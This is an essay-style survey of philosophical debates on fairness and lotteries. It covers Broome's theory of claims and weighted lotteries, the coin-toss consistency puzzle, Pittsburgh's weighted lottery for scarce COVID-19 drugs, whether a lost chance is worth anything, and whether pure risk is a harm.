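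A harder problem is how much small chances are worth. If a chance is worth its square root, a 1 per cent chance of being saved is worth a tenth of being saved, so giving that chance to each of a hundred people is worth as much as saving ten of them. A planner who adds up these values would draw lots to save one person out of a hundred rather than save five others for certain, which is hard to accept. A gentler curve avoids this result, but Ellsberg's bets involve chances of a third or more, so they provide little evidence of the curve's shape near zero.

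### Why not toss again?

If Coin is better than Named, it may seem that we should never act on the result of a toss. Once the coin has landed heads, saving Ann gives Bob no chance, while another toss would give him one. Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) has the best-known version of this puzzle, which continues the story of the mother with one present for two children. Hayashi's *Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (2011) quotes it in full.

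Before the mother tosses her coin, her son Benjamin gets her to sign a statement that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister Abigail. Benjamin loses the toss. He would have taken the treat if he had won, but now he shows her the statement and demands another toss. She replies, "You had your chance!" and gives the treat to Abigail.

The mother can reasonably answer that tossing again would give the children unequal chances, which is what she was trying to avoid. If Benjamin keeps the treat when he wins and gets a second toss when he loses, his overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail's is ¼. If Abigail could demand new tosses too, the tossing might go on indefinitely.

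But the arithmetic includes the first toss, and Benjamin can ask why his mother should count a toss that is over. If she considers only what can still happen, she is choosing between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin for it, and she preferred the toss when she faced that choice before. Fleurbaey traces the charge of inconsistency over time to Roger Myerson, Broome and Peter Hammond. Economists often call the principle behind Benjamin's demand "consequentialism", but Hayashi prefers "forward-lookingness" because consequentialism means something else in ethics.

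According to Hayashi, Hammond proved that if a rule for social choice respects the Pareto principle, is forward-looking and never departs from its own plans, it must maximise a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. Harsanyi reached the same conclusion by another route. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that anyone who cares about the process over and above the outcome must give up either forward-lookingness or consistency over time. They expect that many people give up consistency, accepting a fair draw beforehand and then objecting to the unequal result. They think every parent of two or more children has seen this happen.

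Epstein and Segal would give up forward-lookingness. Fleurbaey reports their reply that decisions may depend on the past, and that we should calculate people's expected utilities as they stood at the relevant time, before the first toss. From that standpoint, giving Abigail the treat completes a fair procedure, and a second toss would spoil it. Fleurbaey adds that it makes sense to be indifferent between a prospect like Coin before the draw and a prospect like Named once Ann has already won a fair draw.

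Hayashi agrees that the past should count, but he does not think it is enough for the mother to say that she is sticking to her plan. If she has no other reason, she is a "slave" of the past. He wants her judgement after the toss to be defensible in its own right. He proposes that it have the same general form as her judgement before the toss, with weights on each child's interests that may change in light of what happened.

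Bradley and Stefánsson give a reason to stand by the result that still holds after the coin has landed. If having a chance is good in itself, the first toss benefited both children, and going back on it would take away part of that benefit. They test the idea on a case in which breaking the plan is more tempting. A planner can either give a good to Carol or toss a coin for it between Ann and Bob, which would slightly reduce the winner's benefit. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But if Ann wins, Carol would now benefit slightly more from the good than Ann would, and the toss is over, so a forward-looking planner would give the good to Carol. Knowing this in advance, she would see no point in tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that giving the good to Carol would destroy the chances that the toss had given Ann and Bob, so the planner has a reason to give it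 to Ann, and can foresee that she will. They also mention another explanation, from Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that the winner of a toss owns the good and nobody else still has a claim to it.

Broome's redescription leads to the same choice. If "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", then the mother has different options after the toss than she had before it, and she can be forward-looking and still refuse to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this formally satisfies the principle of forward-lookingness, but they suspect that it abandons the idea behind the principle. If the description of a future outcome includes what happened in the past, the past still affects the choice. It therefore makes little practical difference whether we reject forward-lookingness or redescribe the outcomes, since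 either way we have to explain why a past chance matters now.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* questions whether inconsistency would be a failing at all. The argument concerns individuals with preferences like Allais's, but it also applies to the mother. If she values the spread of chances as an end in itself, and her preferences change when the coin lands, she is responding to a change in something she cares about and has made no mistake by her own standards. If she values chances only for the outcomes they may bring, the change in chances gives her no reason to abandon her plan, and she can stick to it. Neither case proves that she is irrational, though she would still have trouble sharing out treats if she kept changing her mind.

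The mother's answer depends on when she makes her decision. She has to settle what heads and tails will mean before she knows how the coin has landed, because otherwise she is choosing a child rather than a procedure. Her answer also depends on whether Benjamin really had a chance. Suppose he discovers that the coin had heads on both sides and that his mother had assigned heads to Abigail. Bradley and Stefánsson use "chance" to mean objective probability, so on their view he never had one, even if nobody knew that at the time, and he can fairly ask his mother to toss a fair coin instead.

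## When does fairness require a lottery?

If two patients need the same kidney and have equally good cases for it, most people think it fair to draw lots. Diamond used this kind of judgement against Harsanyi, and Broome's theory of fairness tries to explain it. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome asks when, if ever, fairness requires us to choose between people at random, and argues that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate. His *Fairness* (1990) sets out the general theory, which also covers people whose cases are not equally good.

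### Claims

Broome begins with the reasons for giving a good to one person rather than another. Some are utilitarian. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, imagines a parent who wins a laptop and gives it to the child who is learning to program, because she may write a game that her brother will enjoy too. Other reasons are side constraints, which directly settle what someone may do. If two people are lost in a desert and one owns the last bottle of water, the other may not simply take it.

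A claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to that person. A patient has a claim to her doctor's help, for example. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, but Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a need is not always enough. Someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim on most of the people who could spare one.

To show why claims need special treatment, Broome describes a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. The candidates are alike, except that one of them has a talent that would help her carry out the mission well, though not survive it. If we just weigh all the reasons, she has to go. Everyone has an equally strong reason to stay behind, so those reasons cancel out and her talent decides who goes. Giving those reasons more weight makes no difference, because they still cancel out. Broome thinks it would be unfair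 to send her on these grounds, unless it is vital that the mission goes perfectly.

Fairness, he proposes, requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims call for equal satisfaction and stronger claims for more, but weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones". With a good that we can divide, the rule is easy to state. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes it as

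a person's share = the strength of her claim ÷ the total strength of all the claims.

If Ann's claim to some grain is twice as strong as Bob's, she should get two-thirds of it. If the good is instead a kidney, which can't be usefully divided, Broome would give her a two-thirds chance of getting the whole kidney. He would therefore hold an ordinary lottery when people have equal claims to an indivisible good, and a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get higher chances, when their claims are unequal. He calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction", though whether it is worth anything to a person who loses is a separate question.

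A lottery is still only second best. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a good and a lottery gives it to one of them, they have had equal chances, but their claims are not equally satisfied. Withholding the good from both would be perfectly fair, and giving it to one of them outright would be less fair than the lottery. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to be saved, Together is the fairest of the three prospects because it saves both or neither, followed by Coin and then Named. Neither kind of egalitarian has quite this ranking, since those who look at chances rank Coin level with Together and those who look at outcomes rank it level with Named.

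### One dose for two patients

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, and Ann and Bob will both die without it. With the drug, Ann has a 90 per cent chance of survival and Bob has a 30 per cent chance. Suppose Ann's claim to the dose is three times as strong as Bob's because she would benefit more. A lottery weighted in proportion to their claims gives Ann a 75 per cent chance of the dose and Bob a 25 per cent chance.

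| Procedure | Ann survives | Bob survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Weighted lottery (75:25) | 67.5% | 7.5% | 0.75 |
| Equal lottery (50:50) | 45% | 15% | 0.60 |

Compared with giving Ann the dose, the weighted lottery saves 0.15 fewer lives on average, or 15 extra deaths in a hundred such cases. The equal lottery causes twice as many extra deaths. More generally, if the two benefits are a and b, with a the larger, and claims are proportional to benefits, the weighted lottery lowers the expected benefit by b(a − b)/(a + b). This loss is small when the claims are nearly equal, because it then matters little who wins, and when Bob's claim is tiny, because he then hardly ever wins. A ratio of three to one gives close to the largest loss.

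Broome does not think we must always accept this loss. On his view, we should satisfy people's claims and satisfy them in proportion to their strength, but only the second is a matter of fairness. Fairness is one good among others, and a large enough gain in other goods can outweigh it. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, finds this conflict in medical rationing. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a starker case, in which we can save either five people or one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, explains that all six people have equally strong claims, and the coin gives each of them the same chance. But tossing would save three people on average, while we could save five for certain. Broome concludes that we should save the five without tossing, even though this is unfair to the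 one.

Piller reports that Broome has no formula for these comparisons, and two of Wu's cases suggest that a lottery's expected loss of life-years can't settle them alone. Mary would gain 19 years of life from a kidney and Larry would gain one, so a weighted lottery gives Mary 19 chances in 20. Carla would gain 11 years and Karl nine, so Carla has 11 chances in 20. Wu would give Mary the kidney outright but hold the lottery for Carla and Karl, because Mary has so much to lose. Yet by the formula above, both lotteries lose exactly 0.9 years on average, since Mary would lose more than Carla but is much less likely to lose. Unless we give extra weight to large losses, the two cases must differ in how much the lottery adds to fairness. Without a lottery, Larry misses a 5 per cent chance of the kidney and Karl misses a 45 per cent chance.

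### Should the stronger claim simply win?

The philosopher Brad Hooker doubts that weaker claims deserve any chance. Suppose Ann needs a medicine to save her life, Bob needs it to save his little finger, and a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger. Broome's rule seems to give Bob about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, which would leave Ann to die. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give Ann the medicine without a lottery.

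Piller replies that Broome can agree. A weighted lottery is a fair procedure, but it may produce an unfair result, and the weaker the winner's claim, the more unfair the result. In Piller's example, two people have worked on a task and one can now go home early. If their claims stand at 51 to 49, a lottery is fairer, because it risks only a slightly unfair result, whereas sending the first person home outright takes a 49 per cent chance away from the second. If their claims stand at 90 to 10, Piller thinks it fairer to skip the lottery, because doing so takes away only a 10 per cent chance, whereas a lottery might send home someone who did a ninth of the other's work. He concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are similar, and notes that Broome recommends them only in such cases. The claims of 3 and 1 for the single dose fall between Piller's two cases, and the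 theory doesn't determine what the hospital should do.

This concedes a good deal to Hooker, and others would concede more. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that hospitals should typically treat the patient with the strongest claim. He thinks Broome assumes what he needs to prove, that the person with the slightly weaker claim is entitled to a 49 per cent chance, and gives no criterion for when two claims are close enough. Lazenby accepts that lotteries contribute to fairness, but he thinks this should count only when the possible outcomes are equally fair, so Ann would get the dose without a draw.

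Broome answers that if two people are equally needy, each should have a half chance, and it is implausible that one of them should lose that entire chance by becoming very slightly less needy. If lotteries were only for exact ties, the slightest difference in claims would outweigh the fairness of holding one, and fairness seems too important for that. Piller finds this persuasive but admits that Hooker's side will think it begs the question. *Fair Bias* (Segal 2004) gives a related argument that doesn't rely on how important fairness is. Any rule that switches from an even draw to no draw makes some tiny difference decisive, whereas under weighted chances a small difference in claims makes only a small difference in treatment. This is also an objection to Piller's compromise, under which the weaker party's chance must drop to zero somewhere between 49 and 10 per cent.

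### Treating everyone equally badly

Fairness, in Broome's sense, concerns how well we satisfy one person's claim relative to another's. If several people have equal claims and we satisfy none of them, we have treated them perfectly fairly. A hospital that left its only dose of a lifesaving drug in the fridge while two equally ill patients died would be acting terribly, but not unfairly in Broome's sense.

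In *Fairness between competing claims*, Saunders (2010) objects to the view that fairness concerns only how well claims are satisfied relative to one another, and does not itself require us to satisfy them. The difficulty appears in Hooker's example of a debtor who owes Gertrude and Harold £10 each, has only £10, and burns it. Hooker thinks fairness required the debtor to pay them £5 each. Wu replies that Gertrude's complaint has nothing to do with Harold, because the debtor promised her money and she could make the same complaint if Harold did not exist.

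Piller defends Broome with the case of a lecturer who marks essays by rolling dice. The students can complain because they have a claim to proper marking, but none of them has been treated worse than the others in this respect. Now suppose the lecturer reads one essay carefully, gives it a poor mark, and rolls dice for the rest. The student who wrote that essay has a new complaint, because everyone else had a chance of a lucky roll. Piller thinks we need a word for such complaints, and that "fairness" is a natural choice. He recalls the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 student protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten.

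On this defence, the dispute is partly about how to use the word "fairness". Saunders and Hooker could accept that there are comparative complaints and still use the word for something wider. But the choice of meaning affects how much we can infer from equal treatment. If Broome is right about what fairness is, an official who shows that a policy is fair has not yet shown that it respects anybody's claims.

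On the alternative view, being fair means satisfying people's claims as far as possible while treating the claims equally. Suppose there are two doses for three patients, whose claims have strengths 4, 3 and 3. Their proportional shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 of a dose, so each patient should have that chance of a whole dose, and neither dose should be wasted. A lottery can achieve this by treating the first and second patients with probability 0.4, the first and third with probability 0.4, and the second and third with probability 0.2. On this view the lottery is completely fair and no longer second best, because it gives everyone as much as equal treatment allows.

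The same method gives an odd answer when claims are very different in size. Suppose there are 1,999 indivisible units of a good, one person has a claim to 1,000 of them, and a thousand others have a claim to one each, so there is one unit too few. The method gives a half chance that the large claimant ends up one unit short, and a half chance that one of the small claimants gets nothing. Broome, who wants the final distribution to be as close to proportional as possible, can give the large claimant 999. This seems more sensible, because the large claimant falls short by only a tenth of one per cent and everyone else gets their full unit.

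### How strong is a claim?

In 2015 James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected in the journal *Utilitas* that hardly anyone could run Broome's weighted lotteries. A patient who will lose an arm without treatment has a stronger claim than one who will lose a finger, but nobody can calculate how much stronger. They argued that fairness can't require the impossible, so it can't require these lotteries.

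Sharadin answered them in the same journal the following year. He says we need only the relative strengths of claims, which are sometimes obvious, as when two patients will both die without the drug. The objection would also apply to sharing out grain, where even critics of weighted lotteries accept that shares should be proportional to claims. And even if we can't measure claims, the principle may still be true. Few people know exactly how confident they are that a baseball team will win the pennant, but this doesn't refute the rules of probability for revising beliefs. It means we need rough rules that approximate the exact ones.

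This is a good defence of the principle, but it helps a doctor less. A weighted lottery requires numbers, whereas giving a single dose to the patient with the strongest claim requires only a ranking, which Fumagalli thinks doctors can often produce even in an emergency. Piller suggests that where we can find only a range, we might choose a number from it at random. He puts the chance for the patient who would lose an arm at between about 75 and 98 per cent. But if every number in that range is equally likely, drawing one and then holding the lottery gives the patient the same chance as a single lottery at 86.5 per cent, so the extra draw does not avoid the need for a precise number.

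Segal shows that even exact measurements would leave a choice to make. Broome asks readers not to take "proportion" too precisely, but suppose we do. For the single dose, the lottery that gives people chances in proportion to their benefits is the one that maximizes the sum of the square roots of their expected benefits. If p is Ann's chance of the dose, √(pa) + √((1 − p)b) is greatest when p : (1 − p) = a : b. With the figures above, the total is about 1.10 for the weighted lottery, 1.06 for the equal one and 0.95 for giving Ann the dose. This is the ex ante egalitarian formula with the square root as f. So if claims depend only on benefits, an egalitarian who cares only about people's prospects and has exactly this degree of aversion to inequality will choose the lottery that Broome's theory describes.

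Suppose a boat can carry 200 pounds, and three people need rescuing, two who weigh 100 pounds each and one who weighs 200. The philosopher Frances Kamm has suggested, for a similar case, that each group's chance should be proportional to its size, which would give the pair a two-thirds chance. The square-root rule gives them 80 per cent. Multiplying people's expected benefits instead gives them two-thirds, but it would also give Ann and Bob equal chances of the dose however much more Ann would benefit. Neither rule makes chances proportional in both cases.

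Segal prefers a square-root rule to the multiplication rule. He imagines a boat with a thousand seats that can visit only one island. A thousand people are together on one island, and another thousand are each alone on a separate island. Under the multiplication rule, the boat has a 50% chance of returning with a single passenger. Under the square-root rule, that chance is one in 1,001. In the choice between saving five people and saving one, the square-root rule gives the five a 25 in 26 chance. Broome would save the five without a lottery, and Segal acknowledges that Broome disagrees with some of his conclusions.

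### Where do claims come from?

*On Fairness and Claims* (2012) raises a different problem. If fairness consists in satisfying claims that people already have, it can't help us decide who should have claims, and nobody can have a claim to fair treatment itself. Suppose a divorced father takes one daughter to the zoo but not her younger sister or the neighbour's daughter. Neither of the girls left behind had a claim to visit the zoo, yet only the younger sister seems to have a complaint. Explaining her complaint by a claim to equal treatment would make fairness the source of that claim, which this account of fairness rules out.

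One reply is that both sisters have a claim to their father's attention, which the neighbour's daughter lacks, and that he has satisfied their claims unequally. This works for families but less well for goods that nobody owns. If one of several castaways takes all of an uninhabited island, that looks unfair even if none of them had a claim to the land beforehand. We could say that everyone has an equal claim to unowned goods. Broome considered the broader idea that everyone has an equal claim to good, but he was sceptical of it.

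Wu thinks that some claims to fair treatment come from people's roles. A donor with two raffle tickets may give both to Oxfam without wronging another charity, but a doctor with one pill and two equally sick patients may not simply pick one. Wu suggests this is because doctors have a duty to treat their patients fairly, while donors have no such duty to charities. By this standard, it isn't clear that the commander in Broome's own example owes his soldiers the same fair treatment that a doctor owes her patients.

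We also have to know what people have claims to. Piller notes that if everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce drug than an old one. If people have a claim only to medical care, the two patients' claims may be equal. The weights in a lottery depend on which of these views is right, and Broome's theory doesn't settle which.

### A weighted lottery in Pittsburgh

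Lotteries are rare in medicine. *Lottery or Triage* gives the example of Oregon, which used a lottery to allocate access to Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. In the spring of 2020, when the antiviral drug remdesivir was scarce, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used a weighted lottery to distribute it among COVID-19 patients in 21 hospitals. White, McCreary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a weighted lottery for scarce medical treatments (*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, 2022).

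Staff set a baseline chance from the supply of the drug and the number of patients they expected, then raised or lowered it for certain groups. If the baseline was 50 per cent, a nurse's aide from a poor neighbourhood received two increases, each a quarter of the baseline, which brought her chance to 75 per cent. A patient whom doctors expected to die within a year from another condition had a 25 per cent chance. These happen to be Ann's and Bob's chances. Each patient entered once, and won if a random number between 1 and 100 was no higher than their percentage.

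| Group | Change to baseline | Average chance without weights | Average chance with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhood | +25% | 48% | 57% |
| Frontline essential worker | +25% | 47% | 60% |
| Expected to die within a year | −50% | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or similar support | −50% | 70% | 57% |

During 24 days of shortage, the hospitals had 55 courses of treatment for 93 eligible patients, and they used all 55. About 61 per cent of Black patients and 59 per cent of White patients won the lottery. The lottery was therefore practical, though the percentages for each group are rough because there were so few patients.

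It is less clear that the weights measured claims. The Pennsylvania Department of Health defended higher chances for disadvantaged areas as a way of showing equal respect to people who bore the greatest burden in the pandemic, which sounds like something society owes them. White and colleagues explain the lower chances for dying patients as a way to improve results for the population as a whole, which is a utilitarian reason. Broome would set the chances by people's claims alone and then ask whether the overall good justifies departing from those chances. Pittsburgh combined both considerations in a single percentage. But the University of Pittsburgh's *Model hospital policy for allocating scarce COVID meds* (2020) did limit the role of chance by giving groups of patients priority if clear evidence emerged that they benefited more from the drug.

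The medical center held another weighted lottery after a shortage in December 2021, this time for an antibody that helped to prevent COVID-19. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme. According to the news site Business Journal Daily, people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods were entered twice, which nearly doubles the chance of winning when that chance is small. The same hospital system's earlier lottery, less than two years before, had increased such patients' chances by a quarter.

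## Is a fair chance worth anything to the person who loses?

The Pittsburgh hospitals had no remdesivir for 38 of their 93 eligible patients. Each of those patients had a chance of getting the drug but received none, just as if a doctor had passed them over. Bob is in the same position when he dies in Coin. He had a 50 per cent chance of living, which he would not have had in Named, but he still died. Was that chance worth anything to him?

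Some philosophers think a chance is itself a good, which Bob received before the draw. Broome calls it a surrogate for the good Bob had a claim to. Others value the lottery because it keeps the official from deciding for bad reasons, or because it shows equal respect. Still others think a chance is worth nothing to the person who loses.

### Is a chance a good?

Almost everyone would rather have a chance than none, and Saunders has taken this as a sign that a chance is a benefit. Henning argues in *From Choice to Chance?* that the preference doesn't show this. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food. If the organisers hand out can openers before giving someone the can, everyone should take an opener, because the can will be useless without one. But the people who go hungry gain nothing from their openers, and nobody has a reason to prefer this plan to giving the winner the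 can and an opener together. Similarly, people may have a reason to want a chance if there is going to be a lottery, but no reason to want the lottery itself.

Henning then compares two ways of choosing between Ann and Bob. In one, the rescuer tosses a fair coin. In the other, the rescuer saves whoever's name he wrote on a piece of paper earlier, and Bob thinks the name is equally likely to be his or Ann's. Bob's prospects of survival look the same to him either way. If the toss gave him an additional good, he should be willing to pay for it. Henning thinks Bob would then be counting the chance twice, once as a prospect of survival and again as a good.

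Bradley and Stefánsson can avoid the double counting, because on their theory of chance-sensitive utility a half chance has a single value. But suppose, as before, that this value is 0.6 for Bob, where survival is worth 1. He should then prefer the toss even if he is 59 per cent sure that his name is on the paper, giving up nine percentage points in his probability of survival to have a real chance. Ellsberg's bets suggest that some people choose this way when money is at stake, but it is harder to believe that they would when their lives are at stake.

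The idea that a fair chance benefits the loser looks weaker still after the draw. Henning imagines that Bob has lost the toss and the authorities consider annulling it and holding another draw, in which he would have a lower chance. If they annul the toss, it will turn out that he never really had a 50 per cent chance. Bob will hardly object, because he would exchange whatever that chance gave him for any new chance of living, however slim. This is good evidence that a lost chance does not benefit the loser, but Bob may still have been entitled to it.

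### Broome's surrogate

The phrase "surrogate satisfaction" suggests a consolation prize, as if Bob received half a chance in place of half a kidney. Henning objects that nothing "half as good" as a kidney would help someone who needs a whole one. Piller thinks this misreads Broome. On his interpretation, a lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not Bob's claim to the kidney. The official has at least treated Ann and Bob equally in the draw, which can be fairer than simply picking Ann even if the chance is not good for Bob.

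Piller's reading makes the theory easier to defend, but it fits awkwardly with Broome's remark that a lottery helps only if a chance "counts as a surrogate satisfaction of her claim". It also leaves unexplained why equal chances matter to fairness when some other kinds of equal treatment do not. An official who gave Ann and Bob a can opener each would also be treating them equally in one respect, but this would not make it any fairer to give Ann the kidney. Presumably chances are relevant because they are chances of the thing Ann and Bob have claims to.

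Lazenby, who thinks chances count only when the possible outcomes are equally fair, also accepts that a chance can partly satisfy a claim. When Ann and Bob have equal claims to a kidney and one of them must get it, he and Broome both favor a coin toss.

Lazenby notes that the comparison becomes more complicated if the kidney could be destroyed. If we think, as Broome does, that two wholly unmet claims are equally satisfied, destroying the kidney is perfectly fair. A machine that gives Ann the kidney 99 times in 100 and otherwise destroys it then has a 1 per cent chance of producing an equal result, while a toss has none. If expected fairness in outcome always comes first, the machine is fairer than the toss, although it gives Bob no chance. Broome can avoid this conclusion by weighing Bob's missing chance against the small probability of equality.

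Lazenby's view works better for repeated draws. If one person has already had a chance and another has not, he thinks this is a reason, other things being equal, to give the next chance to the second person. This makes sense if the earlier chance partly satisfied the first person's claim. But giving the second person priority seems harsh on a patient who still needs a kidney as badly as before. In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, Vong (2015) proposes a "dual structure" view that separates claims to a benefit from claims to a fair procedure. On this view, Bob can have had a fair procedure and still have an unmet claim to a kidney.

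### Keeping out bad reasons

The political theorist Peter Stone values lotteries because they keep improper reasons out of a decision. An official who follows a coin toss cannot choose to save Ann because he likes her or shares her religion. Stone calls this the "sanitizing" effect. The philosopher George Sher had a similar idea in 1980. According to *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann, 2022), Sher does not require equal probabilities, as long as nobody can influence the result for the wrong reasons. Unlike Broome, Stone and Sher would hold a lottery only when claims are exactly equal.

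On this account Bob received an impartial decision, but a lottery doesn't always guarantee one. Spiekermann imagines an official who may give a good directly to the first of two candidates or hold a lottery between them, but may not give it directly to the second. An official who secretly favours the second candidate will choose the lottery. Henning adds that prejudice often operates earlier, when officials judge how strong people's claims are. A sexist official is unlikely to recognise a woman's claim as equal to a man's in the first place.

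Other methods also keep bad reasons out. In one of Henning's examples, the official draws a random day of the year and saves whoever has the next birthday. If Ann's birthday is a week before Bob's, Bob wins only if the draw falls in that week, so his chance is about 2 per cent. The official doesn't know either birthday, so favouritism cannot affect the result. If impartiality is all Bob can ask for, he has no complaint about his 2 per cent. Henning concludes that an unbiased official may simply pick someone.

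Perhaps the official should hold an equal lottery to show that Ann and Bob count equally. Wasserman (1996) is the best-known defender of this view, in *Let them Eat Chances*, a title meaning that a chance of food feeds nobody. According to Lazenby, Wasserman thinks that lotteries have expressive value but do not make the distribution fairer. One can therefore think that Bob's lost chance was worthless and still want the official to toss a coin.

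In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal asks whether a given gap between the richest and the poorest is more unfair if a racial minority is overrepresented among the poor. Many people will say yes. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count must either disagree or attribute the extra unfairness to something other than unequal chances, such as the discrimination that produced the pattern.

### Rigged draws and secret draws

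Three cases help distinguish these accounts. In the first, the official secretly uses a two-headed coin so that Ann will win, and Bob dies believing he had an even chance. In the second, the official tosses a fair coin while Bob is unconscious, and Bob never learns that there was a draw. In the third, from Henning, everyone reasonably believes the coin is fair, but scientists later find it so heavily biased that Bob never really had a chance.

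| What matters about the lottery | Secretly rigged draw | Fair draw Bob never learns of | Coin that nobody knew was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances are goods | Bob gets nothing | Bob gets a half chance | Bob gets nothing |
| Chances are surrogates | Not even partly fair | Partly fair | Not even partly fair |
| It excludes bad reasons | Favouritism | Impartial decision | Impartial decision |
| It shows equal respect | Pretended respect | Real respect, unknown to Bob | Real respect |
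| A lost chance is worthless | Bob gets nothing | Bob gets nothing | Bob gets nothing |

If an official secretly rigs a lottery against Bob, it gives him as much hope as a fair one would have, but the official has clearly treated him unfairly. So the value of a lottery can't lie only in how the candidates feel. Some people think its value lies in the message it sends Bob, but a draw he never learns of can't send him one. They can reply that an official can respect a patient who is unconscious.

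The United States draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 resemble the faulty coin. Wasserman recalls that critics challenged them because officials seemed not to have mixed the lots properly, leaving birth dates in suspicious clusters. Apparently nobody suspected the officials of trying to favour any group, so the draws were fair by Stone's standard. Broome, who thinks a candidate can complain if winning was "never on the cards", would have some sympathy with men whose dates were badly placed. In practice the two standards usually lead to the same choice, because an official who wants to be impartial will try to find a fair coin.

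### Real chances and ignorance

Whether Bob had a chance depends partly on what a chance is. Spiekermann calls a probability epistemic if it is relative to a particular body of evidence, and objective if it reflects the widest evidence that is or could be available. Before a good toss, the objective chance of heads is one half. Once the coin has landed under a cup, the objective chance is 0 or 1, but the epistemic probability is still one half for someone who hasn't looked.

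Spiekermann thinks that this affects what we can say to the loser. After a coin toss, we can truthfully tell Bob that he could easily have won. Spiekermann contrasts this with reusing the results of an old lottery. Dutch universities used to fill some oversubscribed courses by lot. Suppose a hospital gives a kidney to whichever patient drew the lower number 25 years earlier. The draw was random, and everyone has forgotten the numbers. But if Bob had drawn a lower number, he would have studied in another city and might have become quite a different person. It is then not very convincing to tell him that he could easily have won, so Spiekermann thinks the hospital should toss a coin.

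The same question arises for risky policies. The philosopher Johann Frick discusses a vaccine that will save nearly all of a million children but kill about 1,000. In one version, each child has a one in 1,000 chance of being killed by a random process that begins after the injection. In another, 1,000 children have genes that make the vaccine fatal, and there is no time to test for those genes. Frick sees no important difference between the two versions. He argues that a ticket for a genuinely random draw is worth no more than a scratch card with the same odds, even though the scratch card's result is already printed. Spiekermann replies that the buyer of a losing scratch card could have picked another one, but the doomed children could never have survived the vaccine.

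Otsuka (2017), in *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, argues that equal chances make things fairer even when they come only from ignorance, because it is rational for Ann and Bob to value them equally. He thinks that even a coin toss almost certainly has an objective chance of 0 or 1, given what physics suggests about the laws of nature. If so, Bob's half chance always reflected what people didn't know. Spiekermann disagrees about the coin. He thinks a good toss has an objective chance, whether or not the laws of nature fix how it will land, because no human being could predict it even with the best possible instruments. A genetic test, by contrast, could identify the doomed children.

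On Otsuka's view, ignorance of who will die can make things fairer, but an official could not improve matters by destroying the test results. Otsuka argues that this would defeat its own purpose, because people value their chances rationally by assessing the best evidence available, not by getting rid of it. By the same reasoning, a regulator cannot make the risk from a dangerous product fairer by refusing to find out who is allergic to it.

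### Is a risk of harm itself a harm?

If a chance of living is good for someone who dies, a risk of dying is presumably bad for someone who lives. Legal philosophers have debated this as the problem of "pure risk", meaning a risk that leads to no injury and that the person exposed to it never discovers. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who doesn't notice her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but does she also harm him?

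Rowe reports that Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, considers such a risk a harm because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. John Oberdiek appeals instead to autonomy. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam loses a safe option, whether or not he ever walks there. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, discusses Stephen Perry's objection to views like Finkelstein's, which is that people can prefer almost anything, including a risk. Bowen replies that we should expect this if well-being consists in getting what one wants, since a risk that someone doesn't mind then doesn't harm them. He still concludes that harmfulness can't be what makes risk morally important.

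Rowe denies that risk is a harm. In one of his cases, Beth fires at Adam with what she reasonably believes is one live round in a six-chamber revolver, but the round is a blank. The one-in-six risk exists only in her mind, so it cannot set back Adam's interests. In another, she starts a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and will shoot Adam if it draws number 13. Rowe asks when the harm is supposed to occur. Before she starts the machine there is no risk, and once it has drawn a ball the outcome is settled. While the balls are tumbling, a guardian of Adam's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine if they knew from a perfect predictor that 13 would not come up.

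Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers that if anyone could predict the draw with certainty, Adam's objective chance of harm was zero and he was never at risk. The example therefore can't show that real risks are harmless. He compares chance to temperature, since facts about the world determine both, and either can make a run unsafe without the runner knowing. The reply is good, but it implies that many apparent risks aren't real. In Frick's genetic version of the vaccine case, for example, the children without the fatal genes were, on this view, never in any objective danger.

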